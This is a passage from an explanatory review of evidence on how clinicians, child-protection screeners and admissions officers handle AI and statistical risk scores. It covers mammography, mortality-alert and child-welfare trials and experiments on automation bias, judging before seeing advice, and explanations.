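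The trial compared care with and without alerts, so its mortality result cannot establish Chin Lin's claim that it showed AI was "much better than doctors" at spotting early signs of potential death. Lin also said that patients with less obvious symptoms benefited most, because doctors would have given the obviously ill intensive care anyway. This is plausible, and it fits the idea that the alert prompted doctors to look again.

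Doctors may have given patients with alerts more attention by giving other patients less. The trial randomised patients rather than doctors, so the same doctor could have patients in both groups. Low-risk patients did about equally well in both groups, which is reassuring, but this does not show whether high-risk patients in the control group received less attention than they would have without the trial.

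The result also needs repeating elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, includes no other randomised trial that reported a mortality benefit as its primary outcome. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a later Taiwanese trial, tested a score that identifies weak hearts. The score did not change the number of deaths or the share of patients who had a heart ultrasound (17.1% in one group and 17.3% in the other).

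Alerts for a specific emergency can help in a more obvious way. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* summarises a trial of 43,234 patients that used a network to detect a type of heart attack that needs urgent treatment. Doctors who received an alert knew what to check for and what to do if they found it. Emergency patients in the alert group waited a median of 82 minutes for a procedure to reopen the blocked artery, compared with 96 minutes in the control group.

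According to Merschel, 14 military hospitals in Taiwan now use the mortality alert. Several of its developers may profit from sales outside those hospitals. The developers have not released the trained network because it is proprietary, so outsiders cannot do the pattern review that researchers have done on Mirai.

### Faster answers at a safety-net hospital

Mirai's score has also helped a hospital decide whose mammogram to read first. Chung, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*, tried this at a safety-net hospital in San Francisco, where 92% of patients have public insurance or none. Radiologists there usually read mammograms in batches after the women have gone home. A woman with an abnormal result then has to return for more imaging, and often again for a biopsy.

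On one or two days a week, the researchers offered women in roughly the top tenth of one-year risk an immediate reading and, if necessary, further imaging the same day. One hundred women accepted. On other days, high-risk women received ordinary care, and their radiologists did not know the women had been flagged.

Among women who needed further imaging, the median time from mammogram to completed imaging was 1.3 hours with the faster service and 35.5 days without it. For women who needed a biopsy, the median wait was 20 days instead of 59. Other women did not wait longer on days when the service ran.

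The score was useful here because the hospital could offer only a few fast appointments. Mirai flagged 12.7% of the 4,145 women screened during the study, including 17 of the 25 whose cancers were found by screening. The other 8 were not flagged but still had the usual reading.

However, knowing that Mirai had prioritised the women may have changed how radiologists judged their mammograms. The researchers withheld the scores and any image markings to limit automation bias. The radiologists called back 31% of the women in the faster service, compared with 21.5% of high-risk women on ordinary days. At the ordinary rate, they would have called back nine or ten fewer women.

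Chung and colleagues argue that the extra callbacks were appropriate, because 19.4% of the women called back had cancer, compared with 11.4% on ordinary days. These percentages come from only 6 and 10 cancers, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The radiologists may have ordered more images because they deferred to the flag or because the women were still in the building, and the study cannot show which. The researchers also chose the days according to staff availability instead of at random.

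### One radiologist or two

The Swedish MASAI trial used a score to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish screening. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to this standard reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, one radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones. The software also marked suspicious areas.

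| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 81% | 74% |
| False-positive rate | 1.5% | 1.4% |

An interim analysis found that AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The full results, published in January 2026, suggest that this did not cause them to miss more cancers. The 12% drop in interval cancers is less certain, because it represents only 11 fewer women among more than 50,000, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

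The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. The next mammogram might have caught some of the other 65, possibly at a later stage. Others may be tumours that would never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. Later screening rounds should help show how many there are of each, because earlier detection should leave fewer cancers to find.

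MASAI provides less evidence than ScreenTrustMRI about using a score to direct a second examination. A second radiologist can notice something the first missed, but both see the same mammogram, and in the AI group both saw the software's marks. The trial also introduced the marks and the new reading rule together, so its results cannot show how much each contributed.

### What the flags cost

A second test prompted by a flag can burden patients even when it finds no disease. For every 1,000 MRI scans in ScreenTrustMRI, about 63 women had a biopsy that found no cancer, and another 43 were left with an unresolved finding. The radiologists also gave the label "probably benign" too readily. Of the women who received it, 13% had cancer, whereas the same label on a mammogram should mean a risk below 2%.

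The number of cancers found also overstates how many women benefited within the trial's follow-up. The scans found 36 cancers, but the MRI group had only about 14 fewer early detection failures than the control group. Without MRI, the other women might have had a small tumour found at the next mammogram, or a slow-growing one that caused no trouble for years. Based on the difference in rates, a hospital would have to offer MRI to about 47 flagged women to prevent one late diagnosis.

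This may still be a good use of scanners. An earlier analysis of the density-based approach estimated a cost of €37,181 per additional year of healthy life. Strand's team expects its method to cost less because it finds more cancers per scan, but that expectation depends on the comparison across trials, and researchers have not yet calculated cost-effectiveness from the 27-month results. Having radiologists look again at high-scoring mammograms before ordering MRI might avoid some scans, but it could also miss tumours that only MRI can show.

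### When there is no good second test

To be useful, a second test must be able to rule out a flagged risk as well as confirm it. In ScreenTrustMRI, the rate of late diagnosis among flagged women in the MRI group was 4.8 per 1,000, fairly close to the rate of just under 3 among low-risk women. A normal scan can therefore reasonably reassure a doctor. A normal ultrasound is much less reassuring after a flag from the heart model, because the patient's risk of sudden death remains high.

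The benefit also depends on whether flagged women can get the scan. In the MRI group, 14 women could not have it for medical reasons and 90 did not attend. A hospital that adopted the score without enough scanners would leave flagged women like those in the control group, with a raised risk and no further imaging until their next routine mammogram. At the San Francisco hospital, by contrast, the flag directed women to imaging the hospital already provided.

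A judge who receives a score for a defendant's risk of missing court has no test comparable to an MRI scan. The judge can ask about the defendant's job, family or reasons for missing an earlier hearing, but the answers don't reveal whether the defendant will return. If the judge jails the defendant, nobody will find out whether the defendant would have returned. A reviewer with no useful independent information can only follow the score or guess when to reject it.

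## Child-protection hotlines: how screeners treated scores that were wrong

Screeners at a child-protection hotline see a risk score based on official records about the family. They usually also have information that doesn't come from those records, because someone has just called to report what is happening to a child. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault made some scores wrong, and researchers could later check whether screeners had followed them.

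### One number for each call

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. The tool estimates the risk that a court will remove a child from the home within two years if the county investigates the family. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) explains how the county uses it. State law requires an investigation whenever a report alleges abuse as the statute defines it. For other reports, mostly of neglect, a screener reviews the allegations, looks up the family in a county database and then runs the tool, which gives a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 20. The screener then recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor reviews the recommendation.

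If the score is 18 or higher, the default is to investigate, and the screener needs the supervisor's explicit approval to do otherwise. The investigator who visits the family does not see the score.

Caseworkers and judges decide whether to remove a child, so the score could partly reflect their habits. AUT's *Algorithm sensitive to child injury risk* describes a 2020 study that tested the score against hospital records. Children whom the tool rated high-risk were much more likely to go to hospital for injury, abuse or self-harm, so the score probably reflects danger to children as well.

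The Allegheny tool is a conventional statistical model, not a deep network. Since November 2018 it has used lasso, a form of regression that reduces the weights of weak predictors, many of them to zero. Screeners don't see the weights, but they can look up all the information that goes into the score. A screener who reads about several earlier removals has reason to doubt a score of 3. Radiologists using Mirai have no such facts to check, so evidence that screeners can correct the Allegheny tool is of little use in judging whether reviewers can correct deep networks.

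### Scores with missing history

After the launch, the county discovered that the tool's live database queries were wrongly returning zeros for some items. The model could therefore score a family with a long history as if it had a short one. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores the tool should have displayed and compared them with the scores the screeners saw. Most displayed scores were correct or nearly so, but some were far off.

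The researchers used referrals (reports to the hotline) from January 2015 to December 2017. They left out referrals that had no score, that the county was required by law to investigate, or that were about families already under investigation. This left 11,802 referrals.

Screeners responded to the tool by changing which referrals they investigated. They investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after its launch, but among families whose correct score triggered the default, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

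| Referrals after the launch | Share investigated |
|---|---:|
| Displayed score of 11–15, too low | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct or too high | About 30% |
| Screen displayed the default to investigate | 66% |
| Screen displayed the default by mistake | 57% |

If the screeners had followed only the score, they would have investigated the first two groups equally often. They also overrode the default more often when the tool had displayed it by mistake. However, below the highest scores, they treated scores that were too high much like correct ones, so they mainly corrected for scores that were too low.

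Investigators' findings support these decisions. Among investigated referrals with displayed scores of 11–15, investigators accepted for services more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

### Did the screeners notice the errors?

The screeners may not have realised that any score was wrong. Suppose the tool displays a 12 for two families, but one should have an 18. A screener who never looked at the score would still be more likely to investigate that family, because its file looks worse. The rise from 58% to 71% makes it unlikely that screeners ignored the tool altogether, but they may have relied mainly on the call and the file. They would then have avoided automation bias without detecting any errors.

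Among families whose correct score triggered the default, screeners investigated at about the same rate whatever the screen displayed, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. This suggests that displaying the default made no difference for these families, which is hard to reconcile with the sharp rise in investigations of such families after the launch. The fault did not affect families at random, so those with badly wrong scores may have been the subject of more alarming calls. Laboratory experiments can avoid this problem by assigning errors at random.

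The recalculated scores are also an imperfect standard, because the recorded roles of adults in a case can change as the case develops. For example, the county may identify a different person as the suspected perpetrator. If an investigation led to changes that raised the recalculated score, the original score would look too low partly because the county had investigated. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores much less than the false zeros did.

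Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, repeated the analysis with regressions and again found that screeners followed wrong scores less often. They also found slight automation bias: screeners were somewhat more likely to follow a wrong score when disagreeing took the extra effort of getting a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

### What the screeners knew

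The screeners had the caller's account and could still see the correct records in the county database. They had also learned to read those records before the tool existed, so De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether workers hired later would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found no evidence that a worker's ability to make up for the errors depended on experience. This is mildly reassuring, but it does not show how people who had never worked without a score would perform.

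The tool did not display its inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers who saw the false zeros might have discovered the fault, or might have trusted the displayed inputs and stopped checking the original records. Case review seems to have limited the damage without revealing its cause. Researchers had to use pattern review, recalculating thousands of scores, to measure the errors.

### Caseworkers' conversations about the score

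The Allegheny data record what screeners decided, but not why. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 referrals. A random subset of the referrals went to teams that could see a risk score. The scores came from a lasso model with 460 predictors and again ran from 1 to 20.

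The teams reviewed the family's history and the new report and reached an initial assessment before looking at the score. They focused on very high and very low scores but found middling ones useless. One caseworker called a score of 12 "a very neutral number for me".

The teams accepted a score that matched their own assessment and moved on. When a score differed, they usually explained why the model might be wrong, arguing that it gave too much weight to old records or to particular factors such as alcohol, or that it lacked context. One team kept its decision not to investigate despite a score of 19, because the county had already investigated the earlier concerns.

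Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. In one, the report alleged physical abuse but lacked important details, and a score of 16 led a caseworker to urge the others to take the uncertainty seriously. In the other, the team had decided against a new investigation because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, they contacted the colleagues handling that referral and proposed combining the two.

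### Were they right to explain the scores away?

The teams had good reasons to discount many of the scores. The model did not use the new report, so it could not detect a recent injury or a parent who had just stopped taking medication. Middling scores also provide little information, since the estimated risk of removal changes only moderately in the middle of the scale. But a middling score can be informative when the team expects an extreme one. Children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal within two years, so a team that sees an 8 might reconsider how much a worrying family history matters.

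How the teams handled disagreement is more troubling. The model left the new report out of every score, yet Eiermann and colleagues never saw a team question a score that agreed with its own view. Some of the explanations were also wrong. Caseworkers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, but this model did not use them. If a team can attribute any unwelcome high score to old history, it will rarely have a reason to change its mind.

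Caseworkers are unlikely to learn from experience that such an explanation was wrong. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that before the tool was introduced, Allegheny's screeners did not learn what happened to the families they had assessed, except perhaps in rare cases such as a child's death. An office could check these explanations by recording why a team dismissed a high score and looking later at whether the child came to harm.

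The transcripts come from one county soon after the tool's introduction, and the caseworkers knew researchers were recording them. Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant association between scores and decisions, and they take this as confirmation that scores rarely changed decisions. But a trial elsewhere in Colorado suggests that caseworkers could use a score to understand a case better without investigating more of the families with high scores.

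### A randomised trial with 4,681 children

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested whether giving teams a score improved children's health. From November 2020 to March 2022, they randomized which households' scores teams in a large Colorado county could see. The score again came from a lasso model, which used family records, but not the new allegation, to predict removal within two years. Its AUC was 0.76. Teams could ignore the tool, but their notes show they consulted it in at least 73% of cases.

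The researchers then looked for hospital visits that can indicate abuse or neglect, starting 30 days after each child entered the trial. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large if access to the score had no effect.

| Visits per 1,000 children | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| High-priority admissions | 543 | −13% | 0.11 |
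| Injuries | 166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 79 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 15 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Maltreatment recorded by a doctor | 12 | −16% | 0.59 |

Injury admissions fell by about 34 per 1,000 children, or 21%, but this estimate is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. None of the six results meets the usual 5% threshold on its own, but all six are in the same direction. An index that combines them fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which just meets the threshold (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had named the six outcomes before the trial, but not how they would combine them. They report similar results with other ways of combining them, although the simplest, a count of separate visits, gives weaker evidence (p = 0.10).

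The share of children with extremely high values on the index fell from 1.5% to about 0.6%. This result is statistically stronger, but the researchers had not planned the test in advance. The trial found no significant change in removals or in later reports to the hotline.

### Better decisions without following the score

Teams with the score seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. They did not investigate more families overall, or more of those with high scores. Children these teams decided not to investigate came to somewhat less harm afterwards than the corresponding children in the control group. Among the children they did investigate, investigators found injuries in about 11%, compared with 6% in the control group.

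Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from piecing together a long family history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. Teams with the score wrote more often about siblings and custody (up 4.1 percentage points) and about time, using words such as "new" and "prior" (up 4.3 points). The benefits were concentrated in difficult cases, such as those with uncertainty in the notes.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that children's health improved. The notes from the two groups differed only slightly. A model that predicted from the topics in the notes whether a team had access to the score reached an AUC of about 0.55. Grimon and Mills also cannot rule out that any displayed number would have helped by reminding workers to consider the family's history. A trial could test this by showing some teams a plain summary of the history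 instead of a score.

The timing of the score may help explain why the Douglas County teams seemed to gain so little from it. They saw it after making an initial assessment, so it could mostly confirm or challenge what they already thought. In the trial, by contrast, a worker looked up the score after someone had read the allegation aloud but before the team discussed the case and reached agreement, so the score could still affect which questions they asked. No trial has directly compared the two timings, and the counties and tools also differed.

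The trial also offers some evidence on whether workers are right to dismiss high scores. In the control group, where teams could not see the score, children who scored the maximum of 20 but were not investigated later had harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. Where teams could see the score, harm among such children was only 0.1 standard deviations above average, so these teams seem to have chosen safer children to leave uninvestigated. The difference is uncertain (p = 0.07), but it suggests that forcing teams to investigate every high score would have added little.

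The abstract makes the stronger claim that people with the score would outperform the algorithm alone. No group in the trial used the algorithm alone, so the researchers estimated its results using assumptions that favoured the algorithm. Teams with the score appeared to do better unless investigations had implausibly large benefits, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Workers did act on the highest scores in another trial, which randomised 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*). When supervisors had a score alongside the usual records, children at the highest predicted risk received more services and foster-care placements, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The drop probably means that some children were safer, but reports could also have fallen because children in foster care have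 less contact with the families that earlier reports were about.

### Overrides and racial disparities

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, concluded that Allegheny's workers reduced the disparities that the tool would have produced alone. One of the researchers, in a summary of the study for GroupLens (2022), showed how a worker might discount old records by quoting one who said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". Fogliato and colleagues also found that disparities were much smaller with human decisions than with the algorithm alone.

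Rittenhouse and colleagues object that this comparison is "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the tool to work without people. They instead compare screeners' decisions before and after the county introduced the tool, using 79,725 referrals from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, screeners investigated referrals involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than those involving White children. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. The reduction was largest among the highest-scoring referrals, where the tool removed 6.0 points of a 9.2-point gap. Screeners had the least freedom over these referrals, most of which defaulted to investigation.

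In their 2020 and 2022 papers, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova had found no significant change in disparities after the launch. The data in the 2020 paper covered only three years, so they may have missed a change of this size. The effect may also have faded, since Rittenhouse and colleagues' yearly estimates show the overall gap narrowing sharply at first and then widening again, although the reduction lasted among the highest scores. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool and disclose an interest in a data-analytics company. The Colorado trial is also part of a research programme they lead, so much of the favourable evidence comes from connected researchers.

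Both sides could be right, because they are answering different questions. Screeners with the tool may produce smaller disparities than either the tool alone or screeners without it, as Grimon and Mills estimate happened in Colorado.

But a smaller gap doesn't show that the overrides were good decisions. Suppose following the score alone would lead to investigations of 60% of Black families and 40% of White families. If screeners decided half of all cases by tossing a coin and followed the score in the rest, the shares would be 55% and 45%. The gap would halve even though the screeners added no information about any child.

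Evidence about what happened to the children is therefore more useful. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted referrals that screeners did not investigate but that ended with a child's removal within six months. After the tool's introduction, these fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of referrals involving White children and from 3.0% to 2.7% of those involving Black children. This suggests that screeners missed fewer serious cases in both groups, but that interpretation also assumes the removal decisions were sound.

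The Colorado trial measured health directly but included only about 170 Black children. Without the score, teams investigated low-scoring Black children at a rate 60 percentage points higher than other low-scoring children, but the rates were similar when teams had the score. Groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. Earlier drafts also reported a highly significant narrowing of the gap in harm between disadvantaged and other children. Grimon and Mills have since traced that result to a problem with a software command and now describe the narrowing as statistically indistinguishable from zero.

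Studies of other places found little sign that scores make disparities worse. Baron and colleagues found no evidence of wider racial gaps in Northampton County. *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) covered 121 counties in eight states and found that adopting risk models reduced confirmed findings of maltreatment by about 1%. The decrease was concentrated among Hispanic, Black and lower-risk children. Because this result concerns confirmed findings, it cannot show whether fewer children were mistreated or investigators simply confirmed fewer cases.

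## Experiments on reviewers shown unreliable or arbitrary scores

A software fault determined which scores were wrong in Allegheny, but experimenters can choose the errors. Many of the experiments below also simulated the AI, and its advice was often a verdict such as "abnormal" instead of a risk score. The results show how people respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, whatever the kind of model.

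### A heart-sound classifier that got worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether 48 German-speaking physicians would notice an AI system failing. Each physician classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with two graphs of the sound on the screen. Half of the recordings were abnormal. The researchers told the physicians that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then edited its recommendations so that errors increased with each block of ten recordings. In the last block, every recommendation was wrong. The graphs also came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra sign of a malfunction.

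| Block | AI correct | AI's errors | Physicians correct with the AI |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 false alarm | 81% |
| 2 | 60% | 3 false alarms, 1 miss | Above 60%, but below unassisted accuracy |
| 3 | 50% | 3 false alarms, 2 misses | Above 50%, but below unassisted accuracy |
| 4 | 0% | 5 false alarms, 5 misses | 58% |

The physicians would have done better by always following the AI in the first block and by working without it in the other three. The unassisted accuracy comes from a random half of the group, who classified each recording once before seeing the AI's answer and once after. Their first answers were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, so the later recordings were no harder. Because there were only two possible answers, an accuracy of 58% in the last block means that physicians gave the AI's wrong answer 42% of the time.

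Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 physicians mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed a decline. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to a neutral 3.0 on a five-point scale, even though the system was wrong every time.

Physicians may have found the decline hard to notice because the procedure did not include telling them the right answers. They could only see how often they disagreed with the AI. Suppose a physician working alone gets 75% of recordings right, and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. She would disagree with the AI about 3 times in the first block, 4 or 5 times in the second, 5 times in the third and 7 or 8 times in the last. She could have mistaken the rise over the first three blocks for a run of difficult recordings. The last block should have looked odd, but she would still have had to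 decide that the AI was making the mistakes.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed to detect malfunctions, using tools that track changes such as a shift in how common a diagnosis is. That check might have missed this malfunction. With the errors the researchers chose, the AI labeled 6, 7, 6 and 5 recordings as abnormal in the four blocks, so its flag rate stayed similar even when every flag was wrong. To detect the malfunction, a hospital would have needed confirmed diagnoses or a sample of recordings that physicians had judged without the AI.

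The experiment also differed from ordinary practice. Schlicker and colleagues note that 38% of the participants were final-year medical students, although experience did not affect the results. Participants worked in a quiet room, without a patient to examine or vital signs to consult. Real malfunctions may be subtler or come and go, and tired or hurried physicians might do worse. Reliability always fell in the same order, so the researchers cannot rule out order effects. They also cannot fully separate the effect of the wrong recommendations in the last block from that of the mismatched graphs. However, the physicians who answered twice saw the mismatched graphs both times, and their first answers did not get worse, so the graphs alone probably did not cause the drop.

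### Does it help to judge first?

Having physicians answer before they see the AI's recommendation is a form of cognitive forcing, designing a task so that people have to think through a decision as they make it. There were good reasons to expect it to help. People who see an answer first tend to stay close to it, an effect called anchoring. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) also argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people rarely analyse each recommendation and instead develop a general rule about when to follow the AI. A reviewer who has already formed a view can compare the recommendation with it.

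In the last block of the heart-sound experiment, however, physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The difference in how the two groups' results changed over the four blocks was statistically significant. The gap in the last block is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to 27 percentage points, based on the reported standard deviations. This is fairly good evidence that judging first did not help, but weak evidence that it did harm.

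Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. By the third block, the physicians were less confident in their first answers, although those answers were as accurate as before. Their trust in the AI dropped clearly only in the fourth block. They had heard that the AI was 96% accurate, so they may have taken each disagreement as a sign of their own error. They also had to answer again after every recommendation, which may have encouraged them to reconsider.

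Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, found a similar problem with 150 people in Spain who judged defendants from witness statements. A simulated AI was wrong in one of three cases. In that case, 66% of the participants who judged before seeing the AI's assessment gave the right verdict, but only 43% still did after seeing it. Of those who saw the assessment first, 34% were right, which was not significantly lower. Only 10 of the 74 who judged first ended up agreeing with the AI, while 32 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt. Results were much the same in a larger experiment with clearer evidence, where about 30% of each group was right in all three cases where the AI was wrong.

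Agudo and colleagues therefore suggest letting people decide first, using the AI to warn of possible human errors, and having someone else settle disagreements. This would preserve a good first judgement even if the reviewer changed the answer.

Judging first has helped in other experiments. Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people online to identify the highest-carbohydrate ingredient in photographs of meals. A simulated AI was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, while others had to choose first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see them. When the AI was wrong, participants who had to choose, wait or click were correct 27% of the time, compared with 8% of the time for those who saw the suggestion immediately and 49% for people without any AI. The choosing, waiting and clicking designs did not differ significantly, so a short delay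 may work as well as judging first. Participants gave lower ratings to the designs that protected them best.

Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which participants estimated whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. The most accurate participants were those who made their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's and could then revise their answer.

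Professionals may be less willing to change their first answers. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists check X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, with help from an ensemble of deep networks. Eight of them answered before seeing the AI's answers, and afterward changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers. That was about 5% of the answers on which they had disagreed with the AI. Unlike the physicians in the heart-sound experiment, they could leave an answer unchanged.

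The radiologists' independence had a cost, because the AI was usually right. The table shows their accuracy on findings about which experts seldom disagree.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Saw the AI's answer immediately | 96% | 62% |
| Judged first | 94% | 66% |

On these figures, judging first gains 4 points when the AI is wrong and loses 2 when it is right, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. The differences are small and uncertain, and some errors matter more than others, but the figures suggest why a hospital with an accurate system might lose a little accuracy by requiring clinicians to judge first. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of AI assistance in diagnosis, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who used it as a second opinion scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically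 significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, those who saw it first scored 8.9 points higher.

The veterinary experiment also shows how much a threshold can influence experts. The AI gave its confidence in each finding, and a red triangle appeared if this was at least 60%. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of the findings with a confidence of 55 to 59%, but 48% of those between 60 and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the jump at the threshold, which was 24 percentage points in this group and 11 in the group that judged the images before seeing the output. The second group rarely changed its answers, so most of its jump probably reflects the images rather than the triangle. The triangle may therefore account for roughly the 13-point difference between the groups.

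### Two scores for the same applicant

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, looked for this kind of influence in real decisions. Admissions officers at a highly selective American university reviewed 19,545 applications in 2022. Each application came with a score from 1 to 10, based on past decisions, for how likely the applicant was to be admitted.

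The researchers built two models from decision trees, not deep networks. One learned from a single earlier admissions cycle and the other from two. The models were almost equally accurate, with AUCs of 0.87 and 0.88 in one test, but they gave different scores to 14,305 applicants, with an average gap of about 2 points. The researchers chose at random which model's score the officers saw. This let them test the effect of a higher score without giving anyone a score from a model they knew to be worse.

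They measured "algorithmic sensitivity." Among applicants on whom the models disagree, this is the admission rate when officers see the higher score minus the rate when they see the lower one.

| | Admitted, higher score shown | Admitted, lower score shown | Difference in points | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First model scored higher | 4.5% | 4.2% | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Second model scored higher | 4.3% | 3.7% | 0.6 | 0.23 |
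| All disagreements | 4.4% | 4.0% | 0.4 | 0.21 |

If officers had simply deferred to the score, larger gaps between the models should have had larger effects. The researchers found no such pattern. Some gaps seemed to help applicants, while others of similar size seemed to hurt them.

The result is good evidence against strong deference, but a smaller influence is still possible. Lee and colleagues say they can rule out effects larger than about one percentage point, but only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so a one-point increase would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

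They also suggest that the result may have occurred because officers paid little attention to the score, or because they used it but discounted modest differences. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Because every application had a score, it also cannot show whether having one changed whom the university admitted.

The result also does not show that officers were catching the models' mistakes. Lee and colleagues point out that admissions decisions have no objectively correct answer to check them against. Both models learned from past admissions, so either score could repeat old disadvantages. The researchers warn against reading the result as a general endorsement of human review.

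Most of the disagreements involved applicants with middling scores, who were unlikely to get in. Among applicants who scored 9 or 10 on at least one model, the researchers again found no clear effect. But the officers were experienced, and the university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention. Lee and colleagues say the results could be very different where a score is closely tied to the decision or reviewers have less discretion. They also describe a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, in which giving judges the scores had little overall effect on their decisions.

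### Do explanations protect reviewers?

Developers have often hoped that reviewers would reject bad advice if they could see the reasons for it. Experiments with radiologists show how much protection from bad advice reviewers may need. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that was presented as an AI's. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

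| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These drops probably overstate the harm that wrong suggestions do. All the radiologists had suggestions for every mammogram, so some of the 80% accuracy may come from following correct ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also cautions that the figures do not apply directly to practice, because the AI was simulated and the first ten correct suggestions served to establish its credibility. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a smaller effect among radiology residents, who chose the right next step in 84% of cases with accurate estimates and 67% with deliberately wrong ones. Most of the harm again fell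 on less experienced residents, while advanced residents' diagnostic accuracy stayed stable.

Unlike Dratsch and colleagues, Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations, in a JAMA study published the same year. In the study, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients who had acute respiratory failure, using case descriptions that included chest X-rays (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). Without AI, they were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when a heatmap showed which parts of the X-ray the model had used.

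The researchers also built deliberately biased models, including one that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. These models reduced clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. The heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which could have alerted clinicians to the bias, but Healthcare Dive reports that they recovered only 2.3 of the lost points, which was not statistically significant.

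When a heatmap highlights a bone, the clinician still has to work out that the model is using the bone to detect old age, and then decide how far to discount the diagnosis. Later research suggests that such maps add little even when the model is useful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which AI predictions raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a saliency map raised accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement.

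Explanations may work better when they give reviewers something they can quickly check. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises earlier research that found explanations reduce overreliance only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. An explanation that quotes a past diagnosis from the patient's file could meet this condition, because a doctor can look the diagnosis up. A coloured patch on an X-ray usually requires the doctor to interpret the image again.

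### When reviewers resisted a bad score

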